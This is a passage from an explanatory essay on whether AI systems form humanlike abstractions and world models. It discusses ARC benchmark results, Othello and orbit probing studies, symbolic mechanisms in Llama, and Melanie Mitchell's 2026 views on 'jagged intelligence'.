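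In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. The models received each grid as a table of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, but Gemini had found a pattern in the digits that fitted the examples. In another task, the solver had to find the bottom shape in an overlapping stack. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which would have given the right answer on all of the task's test grids.

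| | Right grids, text | Right grids, images | Right grids, images with Python | Right grids with an unintended rule | Right grids with a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested | 3% | 4% |

The last two columns are shares of the right answers, and for the models they come from the text version with Python available. People's 73% counts only first attempts. o3 scored higher in the text version, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The team could not classify another 19% of the rules people gave, so the true figure for people may be somewhat higher than 7%.

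People also saw pictures, so they had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from tables of numbers. They reply that they are criticizing the assumption that a high score on ARC proves humanlike abstraction. This justifies their criticism of the benchmark, but the difference between 27% and 7% may partly be due to the format rather than the solver.

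With images, by contrast, the models' scores greatly understated how much they had understood. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29%, while Gemini stated the rule for 24% and produced the right grid for 6%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times each, each model gave the same category of rule all three times on only a little over half of the tasks. Across all its text runs, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks. It seems that o3 could usually find the humanlike abstraction but did not strongly favor it over other rules that fitted the examples.

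That preference matters when the puzzles look different. In a preliminary test on the newer GPT-5.2, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ? and &. The model's score on ARC fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The rules of the puzzles had not changed, so some of GPT-5.2's ability depended on the digits. But it kept most of its ARC score, unlike GPT-3 when the alphabet was reordered.

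Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made it harder to succeed by luck. They generated 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts and gave each one ten test grids. The best of the open models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. A solver who knows the rule but slips on one grid in twenty would fail about 40% of the tasks by this standard, but slips at that rate could not account for a score below 24%. The study left out the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how well the best systems would do.

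### Games without instructions

By early 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, replaced the puzzles with games. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. People can solve every game, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

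That gap closed within the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At the low effort setting, preserving that reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98%, so the lower score badly understated what the model could do.

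With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. This result bears directly on Mitchell's complaint that networks needed 42,000 examples to learn to solve matrices. Developers can train on the public games, so familiarity with the format may have helped, but Astra still had to discover how each hidden game worked. A shortcut that predicted the game wrongly would have made it use more actions.

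ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The games also don't require a player to stretch a concept as far as people do when they use "bridge" for both a river crossing and a loan. Astra also wrote its notes in its own shorthand, which looks like computer code, with objects, coordinates and planned moves packed into a line or two. It may have learned the games faster than people without thinking about them as people do.

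## Do language models have mental models, and does general intelligence need humanlike ones?

A game score can't show how a system like Astra represents the game, so researchers have looked inside neural networks for world models, the AI term for a machine's mental models.

### What would count as a mental model?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell borrows a scale from the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, a look-up table holds the answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. A simulator that includes gravity can answer all these questions, and Mitchell thinks people's mental models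 are of this kind.

In 2025, Mitchell thought LLMs might have something like maps, because their internal representations of place names partly reflect where the places are. She thought they might also have something like orreries, because they can keep track of who is doing what in a story. She knew of little evidence that they had simulators.

The main alternative to a mental model is what researchers call a bag of heuristics, a large collection of separate rules of thumb that each cover a narrow range of cases. With enough rules, a network could be right almost all the time, but it would make mistakes when something basic changed. Someone with a simulator can make the sun heavier by changing one number, but a network with a thousand rules about orbits would need to replace most of them.

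### The board inside the network

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs. Every move must flip at least one disc, so nobody can tell which moves are legal without knowing where the black and white discs are.

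Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, and learned to predict a legal next move. The training data included no description of the board or the two players. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

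They then tried to read the board from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it runs. They used probes, small separate classifiers that predict from the activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. The simplest probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Slightly more powerful ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time.

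Mitchell was not impressed at first because, as she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the network might only have stored the list of moves, and a powerful probe could have learned to work out the board from it. Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that the same probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

They answered this better by altering the board. Partway through the network's calculation, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, for example black instead of white on E6. Then they let the calculation finish. If the network made no use of the board, its predictions should still have fitted the original position. They fitted the altered one instead, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The researchers also tried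 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play and so never appeared in training. The network's predictions of legal moves on these boards averaged 0.06 errors.

Mitchell changed her mind after Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got the simplest probes to work in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). When the probes classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, their accuracy rose to 99.5%. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

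She now accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but she doubts that it is abstract. In 2024, a group of student researchers reported that the network works out the board from many local rules. For example, one unit responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some of the rules contradict each other, though together they almost always give the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the motions of the planets.

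The narrowness of these rules is less damaging than it sounds, because a person's model of Othello also runs on neurons, many of which may respond to something just as narrow. The rules need only add up to a board that the rest of the network can use, and altering squares showed that they do. Mitchell also objects that the network could not switch to a 10-by-10 board. A person could, but the network has no way to name the extra squares. On Andreas's scale, the network's model is an orrery that covers one game.

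### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for something closer to a simulator. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, and the same force explains much else. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law.

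They gave the network a little training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, and looked at how well it predicted the remaining forces. They chose this test over probes because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A network that already represented gravity should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in five different samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When they gave a simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law every time.

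They ran similar tests on Othello. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the boards were sometimes wrong, but the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones. The networks seemed to keep as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. But some of what the networks had learned did carry over to a task that has little to do with legal moves. A network trained to say which player had more discs on the board was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% if it had not.

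Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that much of the failure with orbits came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't find a law that depends on distance if it can't measure distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary numbers, with random noise added so that small errors would not build up.

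A network that could see the last 100 positions then became a Kepler. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. A network that could see only the last two positions became a Newton, and probes could read the force almost perfectly. The reason is in the mathematics. If **r** is the planet's position, **a** its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

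**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

Two positions supply the first two terms, so the network has to work out the remaining one, the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions.

The networks therefore learned whatever predicted best with the information they had, and a deeper explanation did not always predict better. This fits Mitchell's guess a year earlier that people form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that machines might need similar constraints. When Liu and colleagues limited a network's memory, they found the Newtonian force in its activations, but they did not repeat the test of whether the network could use it for a new task.

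### A rule inside a large language model

These networks were small, and each was trained on only one game or one kind of orbit. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside an LLM, Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and one unfinished one, such as "cat tree cat", "moon fork moon" and "lamp shoe". The answer is "lamp", because the third word repeats the first. In other problems, the third word repeated the second. The words were random, so associations between them couldn't help, but the model still got 95% right.

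Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, the parts of an LLM that carry information from one place in the text to another.

1. Heads in the early layers compare the third word of each example with the first two, and represent it as "same as the first" or "same as the second", mostly dropping which word it was.
2. Heads in the middle layers use these labels to predict which label comes next.
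3. Heads in the later layers find the word that fits the label in the unfinished example, here "lamp".

To test this, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same third word, which repeated the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. When they copied the activations of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the rule of the prompt they came from. When they switched off the heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left.

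This is a small but real case of abstraction, since the model applies a relation to words it has never seen together. Psychologists had used similar patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. The mechanism is only approximate, because the labels retain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on what they are reasoning about.

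Taylor Webb, who had defended GPT-3's analogies against Mitchell and Lewis, worked on that study and on a follow-up. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such mechanisms appear. They measured how often swapping a network's internal label for a rule switched its answer to the other rule. A network that had learned two rules with a vocabulary of 100 words solved new problems, but the swap worked only 5% of the time, so the network was probably relying on statistics about particular words. With ten rules and the same vocabulary, the swap worked 95% of the time. Even a plain network without attention heads developed the abstract labels if its training data were varied enough.

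This is another reason not to generalise from the networks in the Raven's studies to networks with broader training. But Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama, and nobody has shown that the result holds for everything an LLM learns.

Other papers have studied analogies with more content. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that when LLMs recognise two situations as analogous, their representations of the matching parts tend to align, much as Gentner's structure-mapping theory would suggest. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found a similar alignment in an LLM's later layers. So there is now good evidence that LLMs have internal mechanisms for analogy. There is less evidence that they have the other half of Mitchell's theory, mental models of the kind that would let GPT-3 predict what happens to a gumball in a cardboard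 tube.

### Meaning without a body

Some critics think this search is pointless, because a system trained only on text can't mean anything by its words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) disagreed in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that reference, the link between a word and a thing, can't be all there is to meaning, since many meaningful words refer to nothing anyone could point at. On their view, much of a concept's meaning comes from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone understands "bridge loan", for instance, largely by relating it to buying, selling, debt and waiting. An LLM's internal states also relate to one another, so the model may capture important aspects of meaning. Researchers have to examine those states to find out whether it does, because the fact that the model learned from text doesn't settle the question.

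The usual answer is that relations alone don't determine what a system's representations are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) compared a system that has only relations between symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Likewise, the Othello network represents a structure of 64 places and how they change, but nothing ties that structure to discs on a board. This problem matters less for a system that also takes in images and acts through tools, as many now do.

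A better answer is to accept Piantadosi and Hill's theory and ask whether the roles are complete. "Force" should be connected to the motion of an actual planet as well as to textbook formulas, and a concept that lacks some of its connections has only part of its role. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few values of the force on it, and asked for the missing values. Most of the models' answers were poor, though Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three. The test was small, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Mitchell described another gap in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), saying that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then fail in weird ways when asked questions about it.

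Hofstadter, whose theory Mitchell built on, has changed his mind more than she has. In 2022 he reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had been asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and had replied with a date. He called it "cluelessly clueless". A year later, he told Game Thinking TV that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had not expected computers to rival human intelligence for a very long time, and he couldn't see how such deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

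He still did not trust the models, however. That same summer he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice, and warned in *The Atlantic* against treating systems with no experience beyond text as reliable authorities on the world. These views are consistent, because a system can be powerful enough to frighten him and still lack the experience he thinks good judgement requires.

### General by other means

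Mitchell's argument starts from how people deal with new situations, but machines may not have to deal with them in the same way. A reader of her 2025 post compared birds with aeroplanes: birds use power far more efficiently, but aeroplanes have so much of it that this doesn't matter. Mitchell herself guesses that people need abstract concepts because they can't remember millions of specific rules. If so, a machine that can remember them may need fewer concepts. She replies that such rules break down when a situation is new enough. Researchers can test how new it has to be, and in 2026 machines got much further than her earlier writing suggested they would.

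In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, the maintainers of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a major open problem in the theory of computation since the 1970s.

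Progress has been fast on ordinary work as well as in mathematics. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, though it still fell short on most projects.

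Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Some drop is expected, since people make mistakes too, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Still, it is strange that systems from the same generation as the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis are unreliable on questions that people find easy.

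### Mitchell's position in 2026

Mitchell's latest statements predate these results. They appeared in a *Quanta Magazine* interview in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof. She said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI so far. An AI system had recently solved a well-known geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but she was not sure what that meant for other fields. She wondered whether it was like Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which did not lead to similar success elsewhere. She also repeated her 2021 point that what is hard for people can be easy for machines, this time about pure mathematics.

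The interviewer reminded Mitchell that in 2021 she had said machines could not transfer their brilliance to a new domain. She replied that LLMs "don't have to transfer anything" because they have been trained on everything, and that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer, especially in mathematics. Her point is fair for exams, whose questions may be in the training data, but much weaker for a proof of an open problem. Claude may have read about every technique it used, but nobody had written the proof, and human mathematicians also work with techniques they have read about.

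The comparison with Deep Blue is more convincing. Mitchell recalled Eurisko, an early program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. In mathematics a computer can now do much of the picking, because the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a mistake. Most work has no such checker, so a machine could become superhuman at mathematics by searching very widely and be much less impressive where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. The Remote Labor Index is therefore better evidence of generality, because its projects are varied and people have to judge the results. Unlike LLMs, though, Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

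In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell concluded from AI systems' uneven abilities that "whatever 'world models,' if any, such systems may have", they are not like ours. A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, but an AI system may do well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to people. As evidence, she cited a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as five of the kiwis someone picked being smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

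The Apple study is about older models, but *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that she is still right about the unevenness. She also claims less than people often attribute to her. She accepts that LLMs have world models, and a model unlike a person's can still be a good one, as the Kepler network was for predicting orbits. But people lose the ability to guess where it will fail. If an accountant handles complicated tax returns, clients can assume that the accountant will also manage simple ones, but they can't safely assume this about a machine, even one that is better than the accountant on average.
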